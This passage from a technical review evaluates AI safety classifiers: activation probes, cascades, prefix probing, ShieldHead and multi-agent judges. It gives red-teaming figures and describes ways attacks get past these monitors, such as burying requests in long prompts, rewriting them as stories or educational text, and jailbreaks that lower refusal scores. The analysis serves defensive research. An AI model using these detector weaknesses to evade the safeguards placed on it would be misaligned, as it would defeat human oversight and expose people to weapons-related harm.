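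Activations combine information from the prompt and the response. When a model translates a poison recipe the user pasted, the activations reflect both the original and the translation. Whether a probe learns to distinguish harmful content the user supplied from harmful content the response added therefore depends on its training labels, as it does for an exchange classifier. Anthropic's labels cover the whole exchange.

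### Retraining a single layer

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested two ways for Anthropic to reuse a model's activations. One was a linear probe, and the other was a copy of the model's last layer or last few layers, retrained to detect harmful prompts. The copy shares the guarded model's earlier layers but runs as a separate branch, so it doesn't change the guarded model's answers.

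The researchers trained the detectors on about 70,000 computer-generated prompts, half of which tried to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 generated ones and 2,500 that people had written while attacking Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The researchers had all the detectors read only the prompt, because prompts contain most of the tokens and because the guarded model has already processed exactly the text that a prompt classifier reads.

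They compared three kinds of probe. The first averages the activations over the whole prompt. The second scores each token and keeps a moving average,

average at *t* = 0.5 × (score at *t*) + 0.5 × (average at *t* − 1),

and its final score is the highest value that this average reaches. The third adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and uses the activations at the question's last token.

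The choice between the first two matters most for long prompts. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains ten consecutive dangerous tokens, each with a raw score of 3 (a probability of 95%), and the rest have a raw score of −3 (5%). The average raw score over the whole prompt is −2.94, which still converts to 5%. The moving average rises to 95% by the end of the ten dangerous tokens. A single dangerous token would have raised it only to 50%.

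| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than a separate classifier that costs 25% |

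Most of these costs are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

On data like its training data, the retrained layer did worse than its test results would suggest, and its errors resembled those of much smaller classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think that starting from a larger model helped it recognize unfamiliar attacks. That would be useful in a safeguard, which mostly has to catch attacks its developers haven't seen.

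The performance measure averages recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with the range from 0.1% to 1% counting as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This is more informative than the usual measure, the area under the curve of recall against false positives, which mostly reflects recall at false positive rates too high for any product. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that a nine-billion-parameter classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 on the usual measure but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. However, Anthropic usually sets its thresholds for a false positive rate of around 0.1%, the bottom of the range in the 2025 tests, where the ranking could be different.

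Either the retrained layer or the moving-average probe can also serve as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-size model as the second. This cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy.

Nobody had attacked these detectors directly. The people who wrote the 2,500 test prompts were trying to beat other classifiers on other models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, in part because they use the activations of the model that the attacker is already manipulating.

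### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

The 2025 probes classified each complete prompt once. To stop a response partway through, a probe must score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues changed both the scores and the loss in their 2026 paper to handle this mismatch.

Their probe reads the activations from every layer at once. Call the combined list at token *t* *ψ*ₜ. With a list of weights *W* and a constant *b*, the raw score and the probability of harm are

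*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*,

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)).

The first change is to average the raw score over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If one token scores 13 and the 15 before it score −3, the average is −2, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%. Without averaging, that one token would give a probability of nearly 100% and could stop a harmless response.

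The second change is to weight the errors. As in the 2025 loss, the error at each token is −ln *p* for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, but *p* now comes from the averaged score. The probe's loss is a weighted average of these errors, in which the weight on token *t* is

*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(*z̄*/τ),

and the sum runs over all the scored tokens. Tokens that the probe considers harmful get large weights, and tokens that it considers harmless get almost none. The temperature τ controls how strong this effect is. A very low temperature puts all the weight on the highest score, and a very high one weights every token equally. Anthropic used a temperature of 1.

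Suppose an exchange has three scored tokens with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3. The weights are about 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the errors are 3.05, 3.05 and 0.05, so the loss is

0.002 × 3.05 + 0.002 × 3.05 + 0.995 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06.

A plain average of the same errors would be 2.05. The table compares the two methods for this exchange and for two variations.

| Averaged scores | Label | Weighted loss | Plain average |
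|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, 3 | Harmful | 0.06 | 2.05 |
| −3, −3, 3 | Harmless | 3.03 | 1.05 |
| −3, −3, −3 | Harmful | 3.05 | 3.05 |

In the first row, the opening looks harmless and the probe detects the harm when it appears, so almost nothing needs correcting. The plain average would still train the probe to score the harmless opening as harmful. In the second row, the high score is a false alarm, which the weighted loss penalizes about three times as heavily as the plain average does. This suits a system where one flag ends the response. The third row shows that giving every token a low score doesn't avoid the penalty, because equal scores get equal weights.

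The cumulative-maximum loss from 2025 deals with the same problem but only partly stops harmless openings from getting higher scores. In tests on their recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the weighted loss with averaging let fewer attacks through than the cumulative maximum, including the version phased in during training.

At deployment, a moving average like the one from 2025 replaces the 16-token window. The system then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues didn't try the moving average during training, so the deployed probe smooths its scores a little differently than it did in training.

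### How the probe did on recorded attacks

For their main tests, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They used about a quarter of their exchange-classifier data and found that more data didn't help. A large classifier gave each exchange a graded label instead of the usual 0 or 1, although binary labels worked about as well.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set every detector to refuse the same 0.1% share of WildChat conversations. The probe let fewer attacks through than the small classifier from the first stage of Anthropic's cascade, and nearly matched the Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier from the second stage.

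About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe when it used every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer. Averaging the scores and weighting the loss each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. A window of around 16 tokens did better than shorter ones, which let isolated spikes through, and longer ones, which presumably dilute brief passages of harmful text.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many more, but the problem could be serious for chemists and biologists. Setting the detectors to the same refusal rate on WildChat doesn't prevent this, because most WildChat conversations aren't about science.

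The 1.4% may be too low for two reasons. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged the exchange at any point, even if the harmful text had already appeared. The attackers also wrote these prompts against other safeguards and couldn't adapt them to the probe.

### Checking the cost comparison

To show how little computation a probe needs, Cunningham and colleagues take Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as an example. Each layer contributes as many activations as the model's width, and each activation needs one multiplication and one addition. A probe on every layer therefore needs

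2 × (number of layers) × (width)

operations per token. With 46 layers and a width of 4,096, this comes to about 377,000. They compare it with about 8 billion operations per token for a separate classifier based on Gemma 3 4B.

Those dimensions appear to be wrong. The Gemma 3 27B configuration on Hugging Face lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The older Gemma 2 27B does have 46 layers, according to a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, but its width is 4,608. With the Gemma 3 27B dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token, 77% more than the paper's figure.

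Estimates of this kind often leave out the table that converts tokens into numbers, and without that table the figure for the small classifier is a little high. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4B model has about 3.2 billion parameters apart from that table and its image encoder, which implies about 6.4 billion operations per token. The classifier then uses about 10,000 times as much computation as the probe, rather than the paper's roughly 21,000 times, so the probe's computation is negligible either way.

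Probes also save time because they use activations the model has already computed. A probe can score each token as the model writes it, while the exchange classifier has to wait for the next batch.

### Two detectors with different mistakes

Since the probe was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier, Anthropic could have used it as a replacement. It got better results by combining them. For each exchange, Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the two raw scores:

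combined score = α × (first score) + (1 − α) × (second score).

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller separate classifier helped much less, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

This is probably because the two separate classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. All three detectors learned from similar examples, but the two classifiers are language models that read the text from scratch, while the probe works from the calculations of the model under attack. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked the recorded attacks by each detector's score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. An attack that either the probe or the Haiku classifier scores too low is therefore more likely to get a high score from the other.

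They chose α for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure the result, so every combination looks a little better than it would on new attacks. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, since weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally worked almost as well.

The combination can also run as a cascade, in which the probe checks every exchange and the Haiku classifier runs only when the probe's score is high enough. On the recorded exchanges, the cascade let through fewer attacks than running the Haiku classifier on everything, and it used a hundredth of the computation.

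### The production system

Anthropic built its production system on this design to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works in three steps:

1. A linear probe scores the exchange as Sonnet 4.5 writes the response.
2. If the probe's score reaches a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and blocks the response if the result is too high.

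Here the probe's score still counts after escalation, whereas in the earlier cascade the second classifier could clear an exchange by itself. Suppose the probe gives an exchange 4, the classifier gives it −3, and the blocking threshold is 0. The combined score is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 3 = 0.85, so the system blocks a response that the classifier alone would have allowed. If the probe's score were 1, the combined score would be −0.8 and the system would allow the response. As in any cascade, though, the classifier never runs on an attack that the probe misses.

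Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, meaning that it scored real traffic but its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the whole system needs about 5.5% of the compute it would take to run the Haiku classifier on everything. The earlier two-stage system needed about 43%, according to the compute formula for cascades. That is 7.9 times as much, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

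Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to beat the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but no strategy that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares the four systems. Cunningham and colleagues report computation relative to the original pair of classifiers, so the row for computation relative to the guarded model is again based on the assumption that the original pair adds 23.7%.

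| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Computation, relative to separate classifiers | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Computation, relative to guarded model (estimate) | 23.7% | 36% | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
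| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Production queries refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The safeguard adds roughly 0.8% to the computation needed to run Claude (3.5% of 23.7%), not 3.5%. The estimate is rough, since the 23.7% comes from an earlier model and a version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons.

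The saving in computation is so large that this kind of uncertainty hardly matters. The evidence on robustness is much weaker. The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 2.8 per 100,000 queries, and the upper end is well above the original pair's rate. If the production system were no harder to beat than the two-stage cascade, it would still do at least this well about half the time.

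Together, the three newer designs, which read both sides of the exchange, had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally robust and the queries were independent, a gap this large in favor of the newer designs would occur about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that reading the prompt and response together helps, although the guarded models and the red-teaming rules also changed between tests.

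Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the production system had the longest time to a first vulnerability, at 30 hours. This is little evidence of the system's strength, because the figure depends on only one person's discovery. A system with five vulnerabilities also has five chances for one to be found quickly.

The production system refused more queries than either earlier design, about 500 per million compared with 360 for the cascade. Differences in users or models might explain the increase, but the probe's tendency to flag harmless science could also have contributed, especially since the probe now has more than half the weight in the final decision. Anthropic accepted the higher rate in exchange for an eightfold reduction in computation.

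### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google also uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues describe the underlying research, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read only the prompt, and the researchers leave probes that read the response for future work.

Their main difficulty was prompt length. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, with an attack request inserted in some of them. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to classify the prompts. The last column covers attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

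| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 14.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 20.7% |

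The averaged probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because the harmless code lowered the average. The moving average, which Kramár and colleagues took from Anthropic's 2025 work, fixed that but flagged more than one in eight harmless prompts. Taking the highest value over a very long text creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set it off 59% of the time.

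The probe Google selected passes the activations through a small neural network, computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. The weights depend on the activations, so the probe can give more weight to the tokens that matter most. Training an ordinary probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

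Anthropic's 2026 tests don't settle whether its own probe has this problem. Cunningham and colleagues cut the recorded exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. Their probe also uses a moving average, but they trained it with a different loss that penalizes false alarms heavily, so Google's result may not apply to it. The low refusal rate in the shadow deployment suggests that ordinary long prompts weren't causing many refusals, but it doesn't measure how often those prompts caused unnecessary escalation.

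Google also combined its probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and sends only the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. It also made fewer errors, by a measure that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain.

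Probes have two further weaknesses that a test on familiar data can hide. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites research in which probes for malicious prompts had mostly learned to react to trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Classifiers that only counted words did just as well, and both failed on new data. A probe is also trained on one model's activations, so a developer who replaces the model has to check whether the old probe still works or train a new one. Anthropic, for example, ran its experiments with a probe on Sonnet 4 but uses one on Sonnet 4.5 in production.

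### Using the model's urge to refuse

*Prefix Probing*, despite its name, doesn't use a probe on activations. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, measure how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", compared with an agreement, such as "Of course". The score is

(average log-probability of refusal openings) − (average log-probability of agreement openings).

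If the averages are −1 and −4, the score is 3, which suggests that the prompt is harmful. The model only calculates the probabilities of these openings, without writing them, and it can reuse its stored calculations for the prompt. This took 3 to 15 milliseconds on eight open models, compared with 24 to 246 milliseconds without the stored calculations.

The average F1 score on five sets of prompts ranged from 78.6 to 86.1, depending on the model. WildGuard and the best version of Qwen3Guard, both separate classifiers, each averaged 85.6. The choice of openings made a large difference. On Qwen3 8B, openings written by hand did worse than chance, while openings found by automatic search worked well.

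The method has a weakness against jailbreaks, which work by making the model more willing to comply. That change should also lower the score when it should be high. Consistent with this, the three versions that Yang and colleagues compared with separate classifiers scored between 80.8 and 82.1 on WildGuard's test set, which includes many jailbreaks, while WildGuard scored 88.9 and the best Qwen3Guard scored 89.7. Training on similar data gave WildGuard an advantage, but Qwen3Guard's result suggests that this doesn't fully explain the gap. The score also comes from the prompt alone, so it can't reflect what the model writes in response.

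### A detector with almost no examples of added harm

ShieldHead checks the response with a small neural network that reads the model's last-layer activations and labels each token safe or unsafe as the model writes. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ShieldHead took 0.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 48 for the model itself.

Xuan and colleagues had only one label for each prompt or response, so they first gave every token the label of the text it came from. During training, they kept one typical set of activations for safe tokens and another for unsafe ones, and gradually shifted each token's label toward that of the set it resembled more. The word "the" in an unsafe answer could then stop counting as unsafe. Without this relabeling, the average F1 score on responses fell from 81.7 to 79.7.

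The best-known version of ShieldHead, built on Gemma 2 9B, averaged 84.3 on two sets of responses, compared with 84.1 for WildGuard. It beat WildGuard on one set and did worse on the other. Its token labels are less impressive. On 30 exchanges that two people had labeled token by token, ShieldHead's F1 score was 84.7. About 65% of those tokens were unsafe, so a detector that called every token unsafe would have scored 78.6.

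ShieldHead learned from the pairs of prompts and responses in WildGuard's training set. Xuan and colleagues counted how the labels in those 37,976 pairs combine:

| Prompt | Response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 16,647 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 12,946 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 8,356 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 27 |

Only 27 pairs, or 0.07%, have a harmless prompt and a harmful response, which is the clearest case of added harm. A detector trained on this data can learn from many examples of harmless responses to harmful prompts, but from almost none of the reverse. Since 99.7% of the harmful responses follow a harmful prompt, a detector could also learn to treat any response to a harmless prompt as harmless. The activations would make that shortcut easy to learn, because they carry information about the prompt into every token of the response.

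## 2026: telling harm the model adds from harm the user supplied

Public training data contains very few examples of a model adding harm to a harmless prompt. Researchers can more easily set up the opposite case, in which the user supplies harmful text and asks the model to do something ordinary with it.

### Ordinary tasks on harmful text

Chu and colleagues started with 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence. To get these texts, they had a model without safety restrictions write five answers to each of 500 harmful questions, and kept the answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. They paired each text with nine tasks that would be harmless if the text were harmless, and gave every pair to nine models, each of which produced 12,213 responses.

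The moderation classifier labeled each response as harmful or not. Another model scored the harmful responses for groundedness from 1 to 5, where 5 means the content came from the user's text. The table gives averages over the nine models.

| Task | Main source of the content | Harmful responses | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | User's text | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Polishing | User's text | 31.9% | 4.94 |
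| Summarization | User's text | 40.0% | 4.96 |
| Extension | Both | 26.8% | 4.84 |
| Story writing | Both | 32.5% | 4.75 |
| Explanation | Both | 35.2% | 4.94 |
| Style writing | Model's knowledge | 9.5% | 3.02 |
| Topic writing | Model's knowledge | 7.1% | 3.19 |
| Dissemination | Model's knowledge | 14.5% | 4.65 |

Every task had the same number of attempts, so the three tasks that rework the user's text account for about half of all the harmful responses, and the three that rely mainly on the model's knowledge for about an eighth. Most of what the study counts as harmful output was probably text that the user already had.

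One exception is Gemini 3 Pro in the style-writing task, where it gave a harmful response to 41.4% of the texts, with an average groundedness of only 1.8. These roughly 560 responses are probably the study's best examples of added harm, but they count the same as faithful translations in the overall results.

Groundedness is only a rough guide to what the model added. In the extension task, models expand the user's text, so their responses should contain a lot of new material, yet they scored 4.84 for groundedness. Either the models added very little or the scorer, a seven-billion-parameter model, often missed what they added. A response could also score high despite adding a single new step to a long procedure.

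The share of harmful responses ranged from 4.3% for Llama 3 to 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.2 responded harmfully more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo (35.5% vs. 21.7%), which Chu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models aren't necessarily safer. But OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to translate or summarize harmful text that users supply, so some of the increase may reflect a deliberate policy.

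### Whether reworking a text makes it more dangerous

Chu and colleagues think a model that finds harmful material should stop the task and report it, as they would expect a conscientious person to do. They show that models can often recognize such material when asked to check for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all 94 hateful texts in a test under ordinary instructions, but only 27.7% when told to do a safety check first. Five other models given the same safety instruction translated fewer than 5%.

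The case against stopping is that the user already has the text, and that a refusal also affects people with good reasons for the request, such as a moderator who needs to know what a threat in another language means. How convincing this is depends on the task:

- **Translation** adds no facts, but it can bring a text to readers who couldn't have used the original.
- **Correction** can turn a procedure that fails into one that works. If a recipe gives the wrong temperature and the model silently fixes it, one changed number may matter more than everything the user supplied.
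- **Organization** can make a text easier to use without changing any fact in it. A user might paste in 40 pages of disordered notes and get back a numbered list of steps.

A rule against added harmful content works well when the model corrects a temperature, because the right one wasn't in the prompt. It handles organization poorly, since the user supplied every fact and the model only put them in order. Someone who couldn't have sorted out the notes may still gain a lot from the resulting list. The Model Spec draws a similar line, which is easier to apply than a judgment about how much each user gains but leaves out some real harm.

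A developer who prefers to stop all such tasks must instead find the harmful passage. Chu and colleagues used filters to screen the same 94 hateful texts before the models translated them. Llama Guard 3 stopped every harmful translation when each text was submitted alone. When they placed each text among three harmless news passages, GPT-5.2 produced harmful translations of 75.5% of the texts. Having the filter check 300 words at a time reduced this to 3.2%. OpenAI's moderation classifier did much better on the mixed texts, with a rate of at most 5.3% for any model.

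### Comparing severity before and after

Hu and colleagues come closer to measuring what the model changed. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts and sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off. They rated prompts and responses separately for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). A text's overall severity is its highest rating in any category. Severity fell from prompt to response in 61% of exchanges, stayed the same in 36% and rose in 3%.

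The 36% may sound like a lot of repeated harm, but most of those exchanges were safe on both sides. The counts in the paper are enough to separate them:

| Prompt | Response | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 364 |
| Safe | More severe than the prompt | 32 |
| Harmful | Less severe than the prompt | 763 |
| Harmful | As severe as the prompt | 83 |
| Harmful | More severe than the prompt | 8 |

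These proportions don't reflect ordinary use, because the annotators wrote prompts to cover every level of severity, and about two thirds of the prompts were harmful.

Hu and colleagues found that responses became more severe in two ways. In "unsolicited elaboration", the model responds to a harmless or mild prompt with harmful detail the user didn't request. For example, one user remarked that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe, and the model explained how it crushed fingers and broke bones. The violence rating rose from 0 to 2. In "compliance escalation", the model answers an already harmful prompt at a higher severity level. All eight of those responses were fully relevant to the prompt.

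A rise in severity doesn't always mean the response is more dangerous. In the paper's example of compliance escalation, a user describes an interest in bondage equipment, and the model explains how to avoid injuries while using it. The rating for sexual content rises from 2 to 3 because the response is more detailed, but the added detail is safety advice. The thumbscrew answer is also closer to a history lesson than to instructions.

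The scale cannot show any harm added to a prompt that already has the highest rating, as 344 of the prompts did. It can also miss added detail because each level combines two levels of Microsoft's eight-level content moderation scale. The overall rating also ignores changes of category. If a prompt rates 3 for hate and the response rates 2 for violence, the overall rating falls from 3 to 2, even if all the violence is new.

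Severity rose in only 40 of the 141 harmful responses. The other 101 could contain anything from a repetition of the user's words to a page of new instructions, and the ratings can't distinguish these.

Automating the comparison would make it less reliable. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the same texts and compared its ratings with the human ones. Its F1 score for identifying harmful content was 0.87 on prompts but 0.31 on responses, where fewer than one in four of its harmful ratings were correct. Educational explanations and alarming words caused most of the mistakes. When the researchers used GPT-5 to rate 3,600 public exchanges, severity appeared to rise in 5.9% of them. Because GPT-5 produced so many false alarms on responses, that figure could be well above the true rate.

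### Counting usable detail

A different approach is to score how useful a response would be to someone with harmful intentions. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, use such a score to check a method of safety training. A response counts as actionable if it engages with the harmful request and its harmful content has a specificity score of at least 3. For *N* prompts,

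actionable rate = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ᵢ × [*s*ᵢ ≥ 3].

Here *a*ᵢ is 1 if response *i* engages with the request and 0 if it refuses, *s*ᵢ is the response's specificity, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A vague answer therefore counts no more than a refusal.

The actionable rate is the sum divided by the number of prompts, including those the model refused. Suppose a model refuses 400 of 500 requests and gives specific harmful details in 50 of the other 100 responses. Half of the answers it gave were actionable, but its actionable rate is only 10%. The rate measures how often an attacker succeeds, not how dangerous the model's answers are when it doesn't refuse.

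Zhang and colleagues compared an uncensored model with three versions of it, each trained on a different kind of safe response: fixed refusals, the ordinary responses of a safety-trained model, or explanations of why each request was harmful. They scored the responses to the 520 requests in AdvBench on three measures, where lower is safer. One of these, StrongREJECT, is a published rubric for grading answers to forbidden questions.

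| Model | Unsafe, by Llama Guard 3 | StrongREJECT score | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored | 92.5% | 0.261 | 27.5% |
| Fixed refusals | 44.6% | 0.290 | 23.5% |
| Ordinary safe responses | 37.5% | 0.260 | 21.9% |
| Explanations | 35.6% | 0.230 | 20.8% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 92.5% of the uncensored model's responses, but only 27.5% were actionable. At least 65% of the responses were therefore flagged without meeting the standard for usable detail. Training on explanations cut the share of flagged responses by more than half, but the share of actionable ones by only about a quarter. A developer who relied on Llama Guard could conclude that the training had removed much more usable information than it did.

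The measures also disagree about fixed refusals, which made the model safer than the uncensored one by the actionable rate but slightly worse by StrongREJECT. No measure is an obvious standard for judging the others, and the choice of 3 as the cutoff affects the result.

AdvBench prompts are short requests, so almost any working instructions in a response must have come from the model. Measuring usable detail is therefore nearly the same as measuring added harm. The two measures differ when the user pastes in a document. A faithful translation of a detailed recipe is highly specific and would count as actionable, although the model supplied none of the detail. To measure added harm, the scorer would have to exclude details already in the prompt before applying the cutoff.

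### Predicting the next token of safe and unsafe text

Some detectors use the prompt and response together without measuring either severity or usable detail. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) uses an embedding model to turn each token into a list of numbers, so that a text becomes a path from one token's numbers to the next. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) then finds a matrix that predicts each point on the path from the one before. The method needs only the text, so it works on models whose activations are inaccessible.

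The researchers fit four matrices, one each for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses. To classify a new exchange, they check which matrices predict it better. Let *P*ᵤ and *R*ᵤ be the total squared errors of the unsafe matrices on the prompt and the response, and *P*ₛ and *R*ₛ those of the safe matrices. The score is

Δ = √(*R*ᵤ + *P*ᵤ) − √(*R*ₛ + *P*ₛ).

A low score means that the unsafe matrices predicted the text better, and the detector flags the exchange if the score falls below a threshold. (One sentence in the paper gives the direction the other way round, but the paper's decision rule matches this one.)

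The formula adds the prompt's errors to the response's without comparing the two texts. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the model refuses. The errors might be *P*ᵤ = 64 and *P*ₛ = 100 for the prompt, and *R*ᵤ = 36 and *R*ₛ = 21 for the response. The response alone scores 6 − 4.6 = 1.4, which is safe if the threshold is 0. The whole exchange scores 10 − 11 = −1, so the detector flags it because of what the user wrote. The totals also grow with length, so a long prompt could easily outweigh a short response.

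Akrout and colleagues tested the method with three embedding models on three sets of labeled exchanges. The table gives F1 scores first for the response alone, then with the prompt included.

| Test set | Qwen3-Embed | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 72.9 → 71.9 | 67.5 → 67.5 | 72.1 → 73.8 |
| Synthetic safety reasoning | 81.8 → 83.2 | 79.7 → 81.1 | 83.0 → 83.7 |
| BeaverTails | 80.0 → 80.0 | 77.2 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 78.7 |

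Adding the prompt raised scores by less than two points across texts of all lengths, and one combination got worse, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. The gains were larger on Aegis texts of at least 150 tokens, where the score with Llama 3 rose from 72.8 to 77.0. That is still well below the 86.8 that Akrout and colleagues cite for a classifier trained on Aegis data.

The paper presents the method as needing no task-specific training, but someone still has to label the safe and unsafe texts used to fit the matrices. The method probably doesn't use much less compute than an ordinary classifier either, because an embedding model has to process every token. With the Llama 3 embeddings, that takes about 16 billion operations per token, and applying the two matrices adds at least 67 million. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model would use far less compute and did about as well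 on two of the three sets.

### Two analysts and a judge

Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Intent and Harm*, take up the relation between prompt and response more directly. Their system gives one language model three roles through written instructions:

1. A Task Analyst assesses what the user is trying to do.
2. A Safety Analyst assesses whether the response contains harmful content that someone could act on.
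3. Each analyst reads the other's assessment and can revise its own.
4. A Judge reads both rounds and decides whether to release the response.

All three roles receive the whole exchange. The Task Analyst also classifies the request as "generative" if it asks for new content, or "regenerative" if it asks the model to transform existing content, for example by translating or summarizing it, without adding new harmful information. This distinction is close to the one between added and supplied harm. Thota and colleagues observe that existing filters often block regenerative requests unnecessarily.

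But they don't regard those requests as safe in themselves. Their example is translating a bomb-making guide into French, which they call regenerative in form and harmful in output. The Judge's instructions give severe, step-by-step harmful content priority over the type of task, so the system should block a faithful translation of the guide. Whether the model is transforming the user's text can change the verdict only when the content is less dangerous. The rules are written instructions, so a developer who follows the Model Spec could change them without retraining anything. But nobody has tested how well the system would then detect a step that the model added to a translation.

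The system's average F1 score over 18 test sets was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the strongest existing detector on each set. Averaged over five types of threat, its F1 score was 0.95 when the roles could read both the prompt and the response, and 0.89 when they could read only the prompt or only the response.

The division into roles seems to reduce false alarms in particular. In one set of comparisons, the Safety Analyst alone flagged 17.2% of harmless but sensitive requests, while the full system flagged 6.2%. Blocking a response whenever either analyst objected caught slightly more harmful exchanges than the full system but raised false alarms to 22.1%. Blocking only when both objected lowered false alarms to 4.2% but missed about 30% of the harmful exchanges.

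Thota and colleagues also had another model rewrite 8,413 harmful prompts to look educational or defensive, as an attacker who knew about the two analysts might. The share of harmful responses that got past the two-analyst system rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. For a single call to the same model with step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 12.8% to 21.9%.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. One comparison lists the full system's recall as 91.8%, which implies that it missed 8.2% of harmful exchanges, about twice the reported 4.1%. The paper also describes drawing 8,000 examples from each dataset, although XSTest has only 450 prompts. The advantage over a single call is large enough that it may well be real despite these problems, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

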